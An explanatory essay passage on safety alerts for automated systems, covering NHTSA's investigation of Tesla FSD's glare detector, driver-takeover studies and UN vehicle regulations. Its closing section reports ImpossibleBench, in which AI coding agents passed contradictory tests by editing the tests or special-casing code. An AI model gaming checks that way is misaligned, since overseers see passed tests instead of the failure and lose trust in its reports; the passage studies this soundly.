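The best-documented case of this problem on public roads involves Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which examines a possible defect in depth. The document opening that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and six more incidents for analysis.

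FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this system, so NHTSA is focusing more on whether FSD can detect glare it can't handle than on whether it can drive through glare.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Full braking was presumably still available, so this is the same combination as in the example of the bend, with braking in place of steering.

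Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. These crashes can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the file, like the aircraft accident record, leaves out the occasions when a warning worked. When NHTSA closed the earlier stage, it also recorded Tesla's public statement that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. At that point the agency did not know when the update had gone out or to which cars, and it believed that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

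The detector does sometimes respond. Futurism reports on an image posted by Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor turned critic, of a car heading straight into the sun. The screen displayed "Take Over Immediately", with the explanation "Front camera blocked or blinded". Gerber said this happened within two minutes of driving in the sun. The message is clear and may well be enough for a driver who is looking ahead, but a single photograph can't show how long the camera had been dazzled before the alert.

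### What the regulator wants to know

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA requests information that anyone would need to judge a competence alert. It asks for the true and false positives and negatives of both the older version of Tesla's detector ("Legacy Vision Failsafe") and the newer one ("Vision Failsafe Ranker"), and for the threshold at which each responds. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training data contained. These questions suggest that Tesla trained the detector to recognise named conditions. NHTSA separately asks which conditions the detector cannot recognise.

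NHTSA also wants separate measurements of the time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If the alert came 1.5 seconds after the obscurity appeared and the driver took another 1.5 seconds to respond, a car at 30 m/s would travel 90 metres before the driver did anything. Detecting the obscurity half a second sooner would save as much distance as using a better alert sound to cut the driver's response time by half a second.

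According to the letter, an update in 2024 changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Yellow text without a sound is closer to a status label than to an alert. NHTSA asks what led to the change and whether anyone studied its effect on drivers. One possible reason is that the old alert sounded too often, as the A300's whooler did. NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more.

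In Tesla's defence, its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times and warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded. Drivers can also see fog and sun through the windscreen, whereas nobody on Flight 006 could see the autopilot's limit. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also don't give a crash rate, though NHTSA has asked for the miles driven on FSD each month, which would at least provide a denominator.

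The defence is weaker than it looks, because seeing the sun does not tell the driver how glare is affecting the camera. Someone who has driven into twenty sunsets on FSD without trouble has good reason to expect the same on the twenty-first. NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the crashes indicate that drivers may not have known they had met conditions FSD could not handle, or that they had to step in. A warning in the manual also does little if the company's advertising denies the limit, and the letter lists public statements that contradict the manual. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that it "can operate in all conditions".

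Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, lists no step in this investigation after the March upgrade.

### When no alert comes

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made automated steering fail without warning in a simulator. Drivers' response times, and how much they varied, depended on how severe the failure was and whether the driver was also doing a mental task. A model fitted to these responses predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

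Severity matters partly because a gentle drift gives the driver less to notice. A car with 85 centimetres to spare leaves its lane after 1.1 seconds if it accelerates sideways at a constant 1.5 m/s², and after 4.1 seconds at 0.1 m/s². The gentler drift gives the driver nearly four times as long to react, but it moves the car only 5 centimetres in the first second.

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) compared drivers who were alerted when the automation reached its limits with drivers who were not. The 48 drivers, half of them novices, used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a simulator, with a word-matching game available on a second screen. Each driver met eight traffic conflicts that could be foreseen from the movements of other cars, and the automation could handle only four of them. One group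 of 16 had a display that showed only whether the automation was on. The second group's display added a takeover request and information about what the automation could handle, and the third group's showed all of this and the surrounding traffic.

In the conflicts that required action, drivers with only the on-off display came closest to other cars. Drivers with the takeover request and capability information kept a larger gap, and those with the traffic display kept a larger one still. These results support announcing limits, but drivers with the request and capability information anticipated less than those with only the on-off display and paid less attention to cues on the road. They seem to have relied on the system to monitor the road and waited for its request.

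That trade-off is worthwhile as long as the request comes. If a detector misses the event, as in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver gets no request and is not in the habit of looking. A competence alert that works most of the time could therefore leave drivers less prepared for the cases it misses than they would be with no alert. He and colleagues did not set out to test this effect, and its size would depend on how often the detector misses. The drivers were also told to use the automation as much as possible, which probably encouraged them to wait for the request.

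### What the United Nations regulations require

Many countries outside the US approve cars under United Nations regulations, and two of these deal with system boundaries. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems, such as FSD, in which the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer has to declare the conditions in which the system is designed to assist, and the system has to inform the driver when it detects that it has gone beyond them. A system that does not detect the glare will therefore not warn the driver about it, and the approval authority has to judge whether the detection is good enough. Digital Trends reports that the Dutch authority provisionally approved FSD in April 2026 and that an EU-wide vote will come in December at the earliest.

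Regulation No. 157, which covers *automated lane keeping*, is much stricter. In automated lane keeping, the car drives itself on motorways and the driver may look away until the system requests a takeover. The system has to recognise every situation that calls for a handover. If the driver does not respond, it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop the car. It also needs a strategy, such as slowing down or handing over, for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors.

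Ten seconds is long compared with most of the warnings in the accident record, but a car at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, covers about 360 metres in that time. For a known boundary, such as the end of the motorway, the car can start the request early. In sudden glare or a fog bank, it would have to drive part of that distance in the conditions that prompted the request. The rule works if the system detects that its vision is getting worse while it can still drive adequately, or if it has a second type of sensor that the conditions do not affect.

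### Masking without effort

Some findings from research on pilots, plant operators and drivers apply to learned controllers more than others, and masking is the hardest to judge. On Flight 006, the hidden effort could be measured by the angle of the control wheel, so Norman could propose a monitor for it. A network that misreads a road isn't counteracting a disturbance, so its effort does not grow before the failure and may even fall, as it did in the bend.

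The supervisor's experience is still similar. The car stays in its lane through light haze, thicker haze and the beginning of glare, and each uneventful minute looks the same from the driver's seat. Good results therefore reveal little about how much reserve is left, as before, but displaying the controller's effort no longer works as a remedy.

### Status labels and nuisance alerts

The finding that people overlook status labels is about people and does not depend on how the controller computes its output. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, found it again with a production car's display. Eighty people watched videos of drives in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz that showed the instrument display, and half of them were introduced to the display first. This training helped them recognise when lane centring was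 temporarily inactive, and why. Neither training nor a simpler display helped them notice when the cruise control had adjusted the speed or whether it had detected the car ahead.

These viewers were not driving, so drivers would probably do worse. The failure to detect a car ahead is also what a supervisor of FSD most needs to notice. Designers should therefore expect drivers to miss an unobtrusive label for degraded vision, much as pilots miss mode changes.

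Nuisance alerts should also occur with learned controllers, where they are likely to be a harder problem. When an actuator hits its stop, it has certainly reached its limit, and the only doubt is whether anyone needs to act. A competence detector may also be wrong about whether the network has reached its limit. If a driver gets an alert in mild glare and the car then steers well, the driver cannot tell whether the alert was false or the network steered correctly by luck. After several such alerts, the driver will trust the next one less, and the designer will be under pressure to make it quieter.

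### Displays without a margin

Margin displays depend most on a definite limit, which a learned controller lacks. Seppelt and Lee could draw dashed lines for the cruise control's limit because it was a definite number, 0.28 g of braking. For a learned controller's competence, there is only a score such as disagreement between networks. A gauge of that score would have stayed low, indicating safety, in the worst row of the table above, which may be worse than having no gauge.

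Some displays show the controller's plan instead. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version that Tesla began releasing to early users in November. In the notes, Tesla promises a live view of what FSD is planning to do. This could help drivers spot an error without any estimate of the network's uncertainty, for example when the screen shows a straight path while the road bends.

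The comparison takes attention, though, and the driver in the earlier example has about a second to make it. He and colleagues found a clear benefit from showing surrounding traffic, but they envisioned information transmitted by other vehicles and the road. A display based on the car's own blinded cameras would leave out the same vehicle that the controller had missed. Seppelt and Lee had this problem in their rain trips, when the display froze along with the radar. A margin display should therefore carry over best where an independent measurement exists, such as a fog sensor or a radar that can check how far ahead the cameras are detecting cars.

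### Late handover

The danger of a late handover applies fully to learned controllers, because people still need time to notice a problem, understand it and act. An autopilot that saturates against ice is still pushing in the right direction, and the aircraft is better off with its correction than without, whereas a network beyond its competence limit may steer the wrong way. In that case it is more like the insulin pump with a sensor that reads too high, where the automatic control is itself the danger.

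Designers therefore have a stronger reason to take control away from a doubtful network early, but no better place to put the car while the driver gets ready. Slowing down is a partial answer because it helps with most mistakes. A car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² for five seconds slows from 30 to 20 m/s, and at that speed the same bend needs only 0.67 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the alarm is false, braking irritates the driver and may surprise the one behind.

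Handover also works only if the supervisor is able to respond. The driver in the 13 October crash told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends, though they had not confirmed that it was active. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera. According to the release notes in Teslarati, version 15 makes this monitoring available more often for drivers in hats and sunglasses, but also less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. Drivers have less time to respond at higher speeds, so the monitoring is less strict where a slow response would matter most.

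### Agents that cannot finish a task

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks such as writing software by issuing commands and reading the results. It can reach something like a limit state when a task cannot be done as specified, although it has no actuator to saturate. The agent can then stop and report the problem or hand over a result that looks finished, so its supervisor is in much the same position as the driver.

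Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. No solution that followed the description could pass, so any agent that passed had got around the task, for example by editing the tests or writing code for the one wrong case. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, did so in 76% of one set of tasks. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models did this. For some models, an explicit option to stop and refer the problem to a person also made a large difference.

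Newer models may behave differently, and the benchmark does not cover an agent that runs short of time or computing budget. It does show a kind of silent limit that the physical cases lack. When a saturated throttle leaves a car below its set speed, the driver can see the shortfall on the speedometer. An agent that rewrites its tests changes the measurement itself, so the supervisor sees passed tests instead of the failure.
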